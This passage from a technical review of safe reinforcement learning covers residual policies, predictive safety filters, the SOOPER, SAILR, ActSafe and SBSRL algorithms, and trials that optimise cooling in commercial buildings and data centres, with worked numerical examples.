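| 0.99 | 0.96 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 10 | never settles |

The same small residual eventually causes 30 times as much error when the factor is 0.99 as when it is 0.7. To keep the error below 1, the residual can be up to 0.3 with the stronger baseline (0.7) but only 0.01 with the weaker one (0.99). A short test could easily miss this difference, because after ten steps the errors differ only by a factor of three.

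A factor of 0.7 is realistic for a robot arm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) added a residual to a baseline that, at every step, commands a vertical movement of 0.3 times the remaining distance. If the arm carries out each command exactly, each step multiplies that distance by 0.7, so 5 centimetres shrinks to 1.4 millimetres in ten steps. This matches the paper's observation that the arm reaches its goal in about ten steps. A slower baseline, with a factor near 1, may have an equally clean safety record when it runs alone.

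In Johannink and colleagues' analysis, a well-designed baseline makes the robot's errors shrink exponentially, but this result holds only if one ignores the learned part.

A push that alternates in direction can cause a larger error than a constant one. If the baseline overshoots, so that an error of 1 becomes −0.99 and then 0.98, a constant push of 0.1 leads to an error of only 0.05, but a push of the same size that changes direction at every step builds the error up to 10. A learner that explores at random could produce this pattern. Even a small error can do damage in the wrong place, since a gripper a millimetre too low may press hard against a table.

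*HiL-ResRL* (2026) lists the hazards of random exploration among the unsolved problems of residual learning. In its method, a person steps in when the robot is likely to fail. *Res-HIL* (2026) also uses the person's interventions as examples of good corrections, so the robot depends less on finding them by chance.

### Only actions with a way back

The safety layer's one-step prediction misses momentum, and a limit on the residual ignores the state altogether. A *predictive safety filter* deals with both problems by looking further ahead. It lets an action through only if it can find a safe way to continue afterwards. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) describe the method in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*. It needs a dynamics model and a *terminal set*, a set of states in which a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. At every step, the filter does the following:

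1. Search for a plan of $N$ actions that keeps every predicted state within the limits and ends in the terminal set. Among all such plans, choose the one whose first action is closest to the learner's proposal.
2. If there is such a plan, take its first action. This is the learner's own action if a safe plan can start with it.
3. If there is none, look for a shorter plan. If the model is right, one always exists, because the machine can follow the rest of the previous plan.
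4. When that plan runs out, the machine is in the terminal set, and the known controller takes over.

Suppose the imaginary ship is now 0.2 units from the wall and moving towards it at 0.5. The learner proposes full thrust towards the wall for a tenth of a second. Afterwards the ship would be 0.145 units away, well outside the safety layer's margin, so a check of the next position alone would allow the action. But the ship's speed would be 0.6, and it would need 0.18 units to stop. The filter would find no safe plan that begins with full thrust, so it would reduce the thrust to about 0.4, which leaves just enough room to brake.

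Real models are never exact, so the filter plans with stricter limits than the real ones. The share of each limit that it holds back $i$ steps ahead is

$$\epsilon_i=\epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho}^{\;i}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

This is the same sum as in the residual example. Here $\epsilon$ allows for the model's error in one step and corresponds to the push, while $\sqrt\rho$ is the factor by which feedback can shrink an error at each step. Wabersich and Zeilinger used $\epsilon=0.02$ and $\rho=0.99$, so a plan has to keep 38 per cent of each limit in reserve at step 20 and would have to reserve all of it by step 58. A machine that corrects its errors slowly therefore can't plan far ahead, however fast its computer is.

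They tested the filter on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor, which had to swing up from hanging to upright without going more than 5 degrees past the top. The terminal set contained states close to hanging still, and the known controller there switched the motor off. The learner succeeded after eight episodes, or 30 seconds of swinging, without breaking a limit. The same learner broke the limits without the filter.

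Switching off a motor is about the simplest possible baseline. Like the starting policy of Berkenkamp and colleagues, it only has to work in a limited region, here the terminal set, and the filter computes how to get there. Some machines have an obvious terminal set. For a simulated car, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) relies on a stopped car being safe. A helicopter can't safely stop its rotor in the air, so it would need a controller that can hold a hover in the wind.

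### Filters on drones

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a predictive filter while a simulated drone learned to fly a figure of eight. They deliberately made the task awkward by setting a permitted area slightly smaller than the figure. Without the filter, the drone was outside its limits on 82.8 per cent of training steps. Penalising violations reduced this to 67 per cent at best, while the filter reduced it to 0.22 per cent. The remaining violations occurred because the researchers let the filter exceed the limits slightly when it found no other solution. The filter's calculations made each training step about five times slower, but the drone needed less experience to learn.

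A learner can come to depend on the filter. One policy scored 214 out of a possible 250 with the filter and only 31 without it, because it had learned to propose unsafe actions and let the filter correct them. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduced this dependence by penalizing the learner for each correction in proportion to its squared size. With a penalty ten times as large, the average score was the same with and without the filter, but the drone still broke limits when the filter was removed, so the filter has to stay on after training.

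They also flew the trained policies on a real drone, where those trained with the filter scored up to 20 per cent higher than one trained without any safety measure. But all the learning took place in simulation, so the flights don't show whether the filter would protect a real drone during learning. For the real drone, they also had to relax the method's central assumption, that the filter allows for the largest possible error in the model. The largest error they measured was 0.127, but they used 0.052 because the measurements contained many outliers.

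The theory does not cover errors larger than the filter allows for. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the model can make a filter fail. They add a second calculation, which always has a solution and steers the machine back towards states where the filter works.

For complicated machines, the model itself may have to be learned from data. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses several neural networks as the filter's model. Strong disagreement between the networks about a state suggests that they lack data there, so the filter rejects plans that pass through such states. An initial safe controller supplies the first data, and the region where the filter can plan grows from there. In simulations of a pendulum, a cart-pole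 and a drone with 12 state variables, the learner had far fewer violations than with an earlier neural-network filter and performed about as well as it did with no filter. To get the method to run, Frauenknecht and colleagues simplified it in ways that break its formal guarantee, and it is still too slow to control a real machine.

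## Safe exploration from a cautious prior policy: the SOOPER algorithm

SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL) limits the total damage a learner may do in each episode, whereas a predictive safety filter enforces fixed limits at every step. It switches to the baseline policy when the predicted total would reach the limit. Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER stays within the limit during learning and eventually performs about as well as the best policy that does so.

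### A budget for damage

SOOPER works on a *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a cost $c$ and a cost budget $d$ to the usual states, actions and rewards. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected discounted cost is at most $d$. Because the cost is separate from the reward, a policy can't make up for exceeding the budget by earning more reward.

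As with the straying drone, the budget limits average damage but does not forbid every harmful event. In one experiment, a remote-controlled car has to reach a goal behind three tyres. While the car touches a tyre, the cost equals its kinetic energy, so doubling its speed quadruples the cost.

The baseline, which Wendl and colleagues call the prior policy, can come from a simulator or from recorded data. In the first case, they train the policy on many randomly altered versions of the simulator and raise the cost wherever those versions predict different outcomes. In the second, they fit a model to the data and penalise the policy for entering situations that the model predicts poorly. Either way, the policy learns to avoid situations its designers know little about.

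### When the baseline takes over

At step $t$ the learner proposes an action $a_t$, and the program calculates

$$C_t+\gamma^t\,Q(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $C_t$ is the discounted cost so far in the episode, and $Q$ is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and then following the baseline. If the sum is below $d$, the machine takes the learner's action; otherwise, the baseline takes over.

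Suppose the budget is 10, the discount factor is 0.9, and the first action has cost 4. The learner now proposes its second action, at $t=1$. If the estimate is 6, the sum is 4 + 0.9 × 6 = 9.4 and the learner may act. An estimate of 7 gives 4 + 0.9 × 7 = 10.3, so the baseline takes over.

The check works because it lets the learner act only when the machine could hand over to the prior policy at the next step and still be expected to finish within budget. PR-SRL's handover depends on distance and does not ensure this.

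The safety proof requires that once the baseline takes over, it keeps control for the rest of the episode. The printed pseudocode instead repeats the test at every step, so anyone who implements SOOPER has to add this requirement.

The rule also requires less of the baseline than García and Fernández do. If the baseline performs badly in some region, the estimated cost of entering that region is high, so the baseline takes over before the machine gets there. Safety therefore requires the baseline to be reliable only from the states where episodes begin. The learner can still visit states that the baseline would never choose, as long as the baseline could continue from them at low cost.

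But SOOPER is unsuitable if the owner will accept no expected damage. Costs are never negative, so with a budget of 0 the sum can never be below the budget, and the learner never acts.

Discounting can also make the rule very lenient late in an episode. In the example, suppose the damage at each step is at most 4. If the machine did the maximum damage at every step from step 19 onwards, it would add only 5.4 to the discounted total, which would still be within budget. An owner who cares equally about early and late damage needs a discount factor close to 1 or short episodes.

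### The price of an uncertain prediction

To estimate $Q$, the program simulates the baseline in a learned dynamics model, whose predictions each come with a standard deviation, $\mathrm{sd}(s,a)$. At every simulated step, the program adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\big(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\mathrm{sd}(s_k,a_k)\big)\Big],$$

where the simulation starts with state $s$ and action $a$ and then follows the baseline. In the example, the estimate of 7 might consist of a predicted cost of 5 and a penalty of 2. If more data halve the penalty, the estimate falls to 6 and the learner may take an action that the rule previously blocked.

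Ideally the program would search all the models that fit the data for the one in which the baseline does the most damage. That search is too hard to carry out, but Wendl and colleagues prove that the penalised estimate is at least as high as its result would be if

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt m)\,\beta}{w}.$$

Here, $m$ is the number of state variables and $w$ is the standard deviation of the machine's random disturbances. As in SafeOpt, $\beta$ is the number of standard deviations by which the model may be wrong. The constant $\bar C$ is the larger of two values: the largest possible cost of one step and a constant from the statistical model.

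This value is very large for realistic machines. With 12 state variables, $\bar C=1$, $\gamma=0.99$, $\beta=2$ and $w=0.1$, it is about 8,800. An uncertainty of 0.01 would then add 88 to the estimated cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1, so the baseline would stay in control until the model was almost perfect.

In practice, the user has to choose λ. In a test on a simulated cart that swings up a pole, larger values kept the cost within budget and reduced returns only a little compared with smaller values.

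### Learning to need the baseline less

The learner trains in episodes simulated by the model, where mistakes do no damage. An episode ends as soon as the handover rule would hand control to the baseline. The learner's final reward is then a deliberately low estimate of the return the baseline would earn from that point.

Suppose the baseline would earn another 20 points from the current state. Training favours keeping control if the learner can earn 25 by continuing within the budget, but favours letting the baseline take over if the learner can earn only 15. The learner therefore comes to avoid handovers only where it can outperform the baseline.

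Ending episodes this way also removes the constraint from the training problem, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it. On the real machine, the episode continues under the baseline, and the program adds the data to the model.

The training reward also includes a bonus for uncertainty, based on the same standard deviation that raises the estimated cost in the safety check. The bonus draws the learner to states that the model predicts badly, within the safety budget. Data from those states lower the cost estimates nearby, so more actions can pass the safety check. Without the bonus, the learner might settle for the best policy it can already certify and miss a better one that it could certify with more data.

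### What the theorems assume

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected discounted cost is at most $d$ in every episode of learning. Wendl and colleagues prove a second theorem about performance. Both use the idealised algorithm, and the version in the experiments, which uses neural networks, meets their assumptions only in part:

| Assumption | The neural-network experiments |
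|---|---|
| Random disturbances are independent from step to step and follow a normal distribution | Doubtful for the real car, which has delays in its controls and sensors |
| The dynamics, reward and cost change gradually, with known limits on their slopes | False for the cost, which jumps when the car touches a tyre |
| The dynamics have a known limit on their complexity (the norm that also troubles users of SafeOpt) | The networks have no such limit |
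| The model's error stays within β standard deviations for every state, action and episode, with probability at least 1 − δ | The disagreement between several networks replaces the standard deviation, without a proven β |
| The baseline meets the budget from the starting states under every model that fits the designers' prior knowledge | Training encourages this but does not prove it |
| From every state, the baseline's expected cost is no higher than the best policy's, with probability at least 1 − δ | Unproven |
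| The baseline chooses its actions partly at random, from a normal distribution cut off at the limits of the actions | False for any deterministic controller |
| The best policy uses less than the full budget, and its own random choices are not too concentrated | Unproven |
| Rewards, costs and actions have limits, and the designer knows the reward and cost functions | The program learns the reward and cost functions from data |

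The paper also outlines how to extend the proofs to unknown rewards and costs. This requires a complexity limit for those functions too.

Some of the assumptions matter only for performance. If the baseline incurs more cost than the best policy in some states, SOOPER remains safe but may not reach the best policy. Instead, it approaches the best policy it can safely reach with that baseline. Even a cautious baseline can limit what the learner achieves if it recovers poorly from dangerous states.

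### How fast the policy improves

*Regret* is the return lost through not having used the best policy within the budget from the start. The performance theorem bounds the total over $N$ episodes:

$$\sum_{n=1}^N\big(J^*-J_n\big)\le O\big(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N\big),$$

where $J^*$ is the best policy's expected return and $J_n$ is the expected return in episode $n$. The *information gain*, $\Gamma$, measures how much about $N\log N$ measurements could reveal about the machine.

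If $\Gamma$ were constant, running 100 times as many episodes would increase total regret only tenfold, so the average loss per episode would fall to a tenth. But $\Gamma$ grows with $N$, and the bound guarantees that the average loss shrinks to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than the seventh root of $N$. Very smooth dynamics satisfy this condition, but rougher dynamics may not.

The $O$ notation also hides a factor of

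$$e^{D^2/(2q^2)},$$

where $D$ is the greatest distance between two possible actions and $q$ is the standard deviation of the baseline's random choices. The car has two actions, steering and throttle, each between −1 and 1, so $D^2=8$. With $q=0.5$ this factor is about nine million, and with $q=0.1$ it has more than 170 digits. The theorem shows that the policy eventually improves, but gives no practical idea of how many episodes it will take.

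The factor arises because the proof has to relate uncertainty about the best policy's actions to data gathered under the baseline, which is possible only if the baseline has some chance of taking similar actions. In Kosoy's work, too, the mentor had to have some chance of taking the best action. The owner of a deterministic controller would have to add noise to its actions to satisfy the theorem, and the noisy controller would also have to meet the budget.

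### SAILR: comparing single actions

SOOPER borrows the idea of ending episodes at a handover from earlier work, including SAILR, an algorithm by Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*. SAILR decides when to hand over by comparing the learner's action with the backup's. Let $P(s,a)$ be the discounted probability of eventually entering an unsafe state if the machine takes action $a$ and then follows the backup. The backup takes over if

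$$P(s,a)-P(s,a_{\text{backup}})>\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small threshold. If the backup's own action carries a 2 per cent risk and the learner's carries 5 per cent, the difference is 3 percentage points, and a threshold of 1 point triggers a handover.

This rule sensibly leaves the learner in control when the backup would crash whatever the machine did next, since every action then has the same risk. SOOPER would hand over to the baseline as soon as the predicted cost reached the budget, even if the baseline had no better chance of avoiding a crash.

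However, the extra risk can build up over many steps. If SAILR's estimates of $P$ are accurate, the theorem limits the overall probability of failure to the backup's own probability plus $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, a threshold of $\eta=0.01$ makes the second term 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Limiting the added risk to 0.01 requires $\eta=0.0001$. SOOPER keeps a running total instead, so the learner can use much of its budget on a single valuable manoeuvre.

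SAILR also has a weaker performance guarantee. With rewards between 0 and 1, and apart from any error left by the training algorithm, the learned policy can fall short of the best one by up to

$$\frac{2p}{1-\gamma},$$

where $p$ is the discount-weighted probability that the rule would interrupt the best policy. At $\gamma=0.99$, the highest possible return is 100. If $p$ is 1 per cent, the shortfall is at most 2 points, but if $p$ is 50 per cent, the bound is 100 and says nothing. This is a serious limitation for someone with an overcautious baseline, because the better policy may well have to take risks that the baseline avoids. Wagener and colleagues suggest improving the estimates as data come in, but Wendl and colleagues object that nothing in the theory ensures that interruptions become rare.

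SAILR also differs in giving the learner a fixed reward of −1 at a handover, however well the backup would have done. This penalty suits a backup that only stops the machine. If the baseline can do the task, the penalty discards useful information, because the learner receives −1 whether the baseline would go on to earn another 20 points or none.

In return, SAILR's guarantee extends to the finished policy without its backup, because the policy learns to avoid handovers during training. SOOPER's theorem covers the learned policy only when it is used with the handover rule, so the rule has to stay on.

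Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on a simulated point robot, whose backup braked, and on a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah. SAILR had far fewer safety violations than standard methods for constrained problems. One version for the half-cheetah used a simple rule that rejected actions based on the predicted height of part of the body. This version had no violations during training, but its final policy was consistently unsafe without the backup. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the rule rejected every action in some states, which would leave the learner unable to avoid a handover.

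### ActSafe: exploring before doing the task

Before each episode, *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) picks a complete policy that would meet the budget even under the worst model that fits the data. It follows that policy for the whole episode, without a handover. The owner has to supply at least one safe policy to start from.

ActSafe then works in two stages. In the first, which lasts a fixed number of episodes, it chooses the certified policy that will visit the most uncertain states, regardless of the task. The data from these episodes enlarge the set of policies it can certify. In the second stage, it searches for the certified policy with the highest return.

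The safety guarantee is similar to SOOPER's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode meets the budget in expectation. On performance, As and colleagues prove that the policy after the first stage is nearly the best one reachable. But the theorem requires a number of exploratory episodes that grows at least with the sixth power of the episode's length, so doubling the length requires at least 64 times as many. Returns during those episodes may be arbitrarily poor. An owner who needs a cooling plant or a vehicle to keep working while it learns would prefer SOOPER, whose regret bound includes every episode.

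ActSafe used Gaussian process models to explore a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole for ten episodes without incurring any safety cost. A version that ignored the model's uncertainty was unsafe on both tasks but ended with higher returns.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used neural networks and began with 200,000 steps in which the learner didn't have to be safe. They reason that in practice this data could come from a supervised setting. In ten runs per task on a simulated point robot, ActSafe then had much lower costs than the methods it was compared with, and its return was slightly below the best of theirs. But this initial phase doesn't suit a machine that must be safe from the start, and SOOPER avoids it by using the prior policy.

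### Simulated tests

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including walking, swinging up a pole on a cart, steering a point robot past hazards, and driving a race car. In each task, they trained the prior policy in a deliberately wrong simulation, then let learning continue in the correct one. For the race car, the wrong simulation left out the interaction between the tyres and the ground.

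The competitors were SAILR and two standard methods for constrained problems, CRPO and a primal-dual method, neither of which guarantees safety during learning. All of them started from the same prior policy and ran with five random seeds. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning on all five tasks, and on each one it matched or outperformed the competitors that also stayed within it.

For these results, Wendl and colleagues estimated each policy's cost by averaging over 128 episodes, so individual episodes could exceed the budget. They did not discount the costs, which makes this test stricter than the theorem about costs incurred late in an episode.

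SOOPER also learned to swing up the pole from 64 by 64 pixel greyscale images, staying within the budget and coming close to the best return. In another test, the prior policy for the point robot came entirely from two million recorded steps. SOOPER improved on it more than any competitor did and again stayed within the budget.

The disturbances need not follow a normal distribution either. When Wendl and colleagues added uniform random noise of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, SOOPER still met the budget without losing performance, although the prior policies had been trained without such noise.

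### Learning on a real race car

The remote-controlled car receives commands 60 times a second, and delays in its motors and the motion-capture system make it hard to control. Its prior policy came from a simulator and took a cautious route around the tyres. By the end of learning on the real car, SOOPER's return was roughly twice the prior policy's. The measured cost stayed within the budget throughout learning.

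In a second experiment, Wendl and colleagues recorded 25,000 steps of real driving with the simulator-trained policy, then trained a new prior policy from the recordings alone. SOOPER improved on this policy too and stayed within the budget. This is encouraging for people who have logs of a working controller but no good simulator.

The published costs are averages over the five runs in each experiment, so one run could have exceeded the budget even if the average did not. Even if all five runs met the budget, the true share of runs that exceed it could be as high as 45 per cent. A gentle touch also adds little to the cost, so a run could include collisions and still stay within the budget.

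### What each part contributes

The prior policy guides learning as well as keeping it safe. Wendl and colleagues showed this by shrinking the radius of the goal that a point robot had to find from 0.3 to 0.15. SOOPER used a policy trained on the larger goal as its prior. A version of SAILR that started from the same policy but used braking as its backup stayed within the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER. Learners that started from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes, even when they had a safe policy to fall back on.

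When simulated episodes ended at the handover to the prior policy, SOOPER used that policy less and less often. Without these endings, the learner had no signal that it was relying on the prior policy, and its costs remained high on the pole and race-car tasks. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' drone developed a similar dependence on its safety filter.

Wendl and colleagues also kept the handover rule but replaced the training method with CRPO, which learns directly from costs. This combination was safe, but it consistently learned more slowly and reached lower returns than SOOPER. The handover rule can therefore provide safety by itself, but much of the improvement depends on how the learner trains.

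SOOPER was tested with three prior policies that differed in caution and return. It met the budget and eventually reached the best return with each, including the most cautious. All three policies were safe, so this test doesn't show what would happen with an unsafe baseline, such as García and Fernández's poor helicopter policies, which crashed.

The uncertainty bonus was harder to set. On the pole task, the learner explored too little when the bonus was too small, and wasted episodes on uncertain but useless states when it was too large. An owner would have to find a good value with few trial runs on the real machine.

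### A successor that samples whole models

Several of the same researchers addressed this tuning problem in a later algorithm, SBSRL. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that methods such as ActSafe and SOOPER are often too conservative and need careful tuning of their exploration bonuses.

SBSRL draws random dynamics models consistent with what the designers know, and narrows them down as data arrive. Like ActSafe, it chooses a complete policy before each episode. The policy must meet a slightly reduced budget in every sampled model. If at least one sampled model is close enough to the real machine, the policy is also safe on that machine.

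SBSRL requires each policy to visit a minimum amount of uncertainty instead of using a bonus. The requirement has no effect if the policy with the highest predicted return already meets it. When no safe policy can still meet it, SBSRL stops exploring because it has little left to learn. On a simulated pendulum, SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with either three or five episodes of pure exploration.

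The safety proof can require an impossible number of samples. To have a 95 per cent chance that at least one is close enough, the theorem needs at least

$$M=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)},\qquad p\le e^{-mB^2/2},$$

where $m$ is the number of state variables and $B$ is the limit on the complexity of the dynamics. For two variables and $B=2$, that is more than 160 samples. For $B=10$, the norm of the test functions in Fiedler and colleagues' experiments, it is more than $10^{43}$. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large, and found that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

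They also tested a neural-network version on a real race car, with a prior policy trained on recorded driving. In three runs it improved on the prior policy and kept the measured cost within the budget. A version that applied the limit only to the networks' average cost estimate had higher costs during learning. SBSRL still limits only the expected cost of an episode, and Vignola and colleagues leave per-state limits for future work.

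## Cooling plants: improving a controller in commercial use

A building's cooling plant has to keep running while people try to improve its controller. The existing controller usually keeps temperatures and equipment within limits but wastes energy, because its designers could not work out the best settings for every combination of weather and demand.

### Handing over a chiller plant

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Each site has a chiller plant, which cools the water used to cool the indoor air. The chillers pass the heat to a second loop of water, and cooling towers release it outside. Running the towers harder uses more electricity but reduces the load on the chillers, and the best balance depends on the weather, the demand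 for cooling and the number of machines running.

The baseline policy was a set of rules from Trane, which provided the building's control system. These rules decide which machines run and set their *setpoints*, the target values that simpler controllers then try to reach. The learner replaced the rules for 12 decisions, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of towers in use. Every five minutes it read 50 sensor values and chose new settings. Its reward was the negative of the plant's energy use.

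Hand-written rules still decided how many chillers to run. A chiller must not switch on and off more than once every two hours, and the learner's predictions reached only 15 minutes ahead.

The learner had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. The program can check a limit on an action, such as a maximum setpoint, before it sends anything to the plant. A limit on a reading is harder, because it depends on what the plant does next. Where the safety layer corrects a single proposed action, this program generates up to 100,000 actions that meet the action limits and discards the ones that look unsafe. Ten neural networks predict each action's energy use and its effect on the readings. An action survives only if

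$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\le u$$

for every limited reading, where $u$ is the limit, $\mu_c$ the average of the ten predictions and $\sigma_c$ their standard deviation. For example, suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F (about 7°C) and the networks predict a peak of 44°F. The action passes if their standard deviation is 0.5°F and fails if it is 1.5°F.

One standard deviation is a thin margin. If the prediction errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, an action that only just met the margin would have a 16 per cent chance of exceeding the limit. Luo and colleagues could use such a margin because the building managers tolerated small violations of these limits.

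Among the actions that pass the safety check, the program normally picks the one with the lowest $\mu_E+\sigma_E$, where $E$ is the energy use, so it avoids actions with uncertain results. But 5 per cent of the time, or about 14 times in a day of control, it explores. It then chooses at random from the same safe actions, favouring those with a low $\mu_E-\sigma_E$, which might save a lot of energy.

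The learner could act only after an operator switched it on. The plant went back to the baseline automatically if the learner broke a limit by more than a set tolerance, or if no action met all the limits. Either company could also switch the learner off by hand, and Trane then had to switch it on again.

The limits had to be corrected repeatedly. Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some of their limits contradicted each other and left the learner with no permitted action. Others ruled out actions that the baseline took, and the team relaxed these limits during the trials.

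### Three months of alternating days

Luo and colleagues compared the two controllers by running them on alternate days for three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran every other Monday, every other Tuesday and so on. They excluded the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller still affected the plant. They then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling demand, and compared the controllers only within each group.

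The learner used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the 9 per cent saving at the university and the 13 per cent saving at the mixed-use building. The learner kept to the limits on sensor readings about as often as the baseline did. Both broke some limits, partly because the managers had set certain ones too tightly.

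This careful design makes different weather an unlikely explanation for the savings. The exact percentages may not carry over to other buildings. The learner saved most in cool weather and at low demand, when the machines had spare capacity, and the trials took place between seasons, so a plant in a hot climate might save less. But engineers had tuned the baseline before the trials, so the learner might save more at an ordinary plant.

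The learner relied on its sensors being accurate. In one case, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The learner discovered that it could set the chiller to 47°F and the main sensor would still read 45°F. This saved energy without breaking the limit, provided that the main sensor was accurate. If the main sensor had drifted and was reading too low, the same setting would have made the water too warm while the recorded temperatures still appeared to be within limits.

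### A data centre that learned only from logs

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoided exploration by training a policy only on recorded data before it controlled the machine. They used this method, called offline reinforcement learning, in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. Each room has 10 or 11 cooling units, and the policy sets every unit's fan speed and water valve. In the baseline, each unit had its own feedback controller, which reacted to local temperatures without coordinating with the others.

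The logs covered 20 months in one room and 15 in the other, or about 180,000 and 140,000 records. That is little data for choosing up to 22 numbers at once, so Zhan and colleagues built some physics into their dynamics model. They connected each temperature sensor in the model to nearby sensors and cooling units, so that the room's layout did not have to be learned from the logs. They also trained one part of the model to predict the change from the current state to the next, and another to predict the same change backwards in time. The two predictions should cancel out, so a large mismatch $m(s,a)$ suggests that the model is unreliable for that state and action.

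The policy $\pi$ then maximises the average over the logs of

$$\lambda Q(s,\pi(s))-\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2-m(s,\pi(s)),$$

where $Q$ is the predicted return, $\lambda$ its weight and $a$ the action in the log. The middle term keeps the policy close to the baseline's actions, and the last keeps it away from actions on which the two predictions disagree.

Much of the saving came from running the fans more slowly. A fan's power is proportional to the cube of its speed, so slowing it by 10 per cent cuts its power by 27 per cent. The learned policy also opened the water valves slightly further, which kept the cooling about the same. The reward penalised high temperatures but set no hard limit on them.

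The operator allowed the learner to control only four units per room at first, then six, and finally all of them. For each stage, Zhan and colleagues compared the energy that the cooling units used per unit of energy that the servers used:

| Units under the learner's control | Saving, Room A | Saving, Room B | Periods compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15–18% | 14% | 21.5 hours over three days in May |
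| 6 | 16% | 16% | six days in September |
| All | 21% | 20% | 24 hours in November (A), 55 hours in October and November (B) |

The system ran for more than 2,000 hours in total, and the air supplied to the servers never exceeded the limit of 25°C.

The baseline figures behind this table come from only 14 hours on two days in May. The largest savings therefore come from comparing autumn with spring, and differences in the servers' work or the cooling water may have favored the policy. Other tests make this less worrying. In Room B, the learner controlled four units for two weeks in summer, and the baseline controlled them for the next two. The learner used less cooling energy at every level of server load. Energy use also fell noticeably when the learner took over all the units in each room, even though server loads were similar just before and after the handover.

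The percentages cover only the cooling units in the server rooms, not the chillers that supply the cold water. In Room A, the units' average power fell from about 24 to 20 kilowatts, while the servers used more than 550. Opening the valves further could make the chillers work harder. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in water temperature or pump speed, which is reassuring but does not measure the chillers' electricity use.

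### Cooling projects in 2026

A hotel project from November 2026 goes further in letting the controller learn on site, but does not yet let it control the valves. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) run a learned policy on 104 cooling units in *shadow mode*, where the program records the valve positions the policy recommends but does not apply them. A newer version is designed to retrain every night on the building's own records, while fixed rules limit each valve to a change of 10 percentage points every five minutes. Ali and colleagues claim no energy savings because the recommendations were not applied.

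They estimate how long a live trial would have to last. If they predicted the old controller's energy use with their method, it would take about four weeks to measure a 10 per cent saving to within 5 percentage points, at 68 per cent confidence. Measuring a 5 per cent saving to within 2.5 percentage points would take about four months. At 95 per cent confidence, either trial would take almost four times as long. By this standard, Luo and colleagues' three months are reasonable for savings of 9 and 13 per cent, but a single day in November is far too short.

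*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports savings of up to 4.09 per cent in a detailed simulation of a data centre, not in the plant itself. The simulation's average error for the plant's total power was 1.86 per cent, nearly half the largest reported saving. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that policies from a simulator reduced energy and water use in the company's own data centres.

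There are also commercial deployments. In a press release about the TenHats data centre, FLUIX AI (2026) describes a system that combines reinforcement learning with human supervision and operator-approved limits. FLUIX AI is describing its own product, and vendors' figures need particular caution. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that reported savings are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can expect.

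### What the logs leave out

Training on logs can't overheat a building, because the learner controls nothing while it trains. The risk begins with its first live decision, by which point it may have learned a lot about the actions the baseline usually takes but almost nothing about the others.

Luo and colleagues saw this in their own model. Under Trane's rules, the settings often stayed the same for months, so the networks could predict energy use well from the weather and demand alone. Their predictions were accurate on the logs but often didn't depend on the actions at all, which made them useless for choosing between actions.

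To find such errors, the team changed one action at a time and compared the model's response with what engineers knew about the plant. For example, two chillers use more electricity than one when demand is low, at about 200 tons (one ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts of cooling), but less at 800 tons. Removing irrelevant inputs fixed many of the errors. The model still failed to learn how the number of condenser pumps affected energy use, so the team trained it only on data collected while the learner controlled the plant. The baseline had produced about ten times as much data, but the learner's data covered a much wider range of actions. The system was never purely offline, because it explored on the real plant and retrained every day.

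A model trained on a controller's logs can also get the effect of an action backwards. A controller opens the cooling valve when a room is hot, so open valves and hot rooms appear together in the logs. On some units, Ali and colleagues' first model learned this pattern instead of the valve's cooling effect. On 26 of 45 units, it also predicted that opening the valve would reduce energy use, although energy use rose with valve opening in the raw data.

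Searching for a better policy makes such errors more dangerous, because it favours the actions with the highest predicted savings. Suppose ten untried actions would all save nothing, and the model's estimates of their savings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best-looking action will then appear to save 7.7 per cent on average. Trying that action would soon reveal the mistake, but a learner that trains only on logs cannot do so before deployment.

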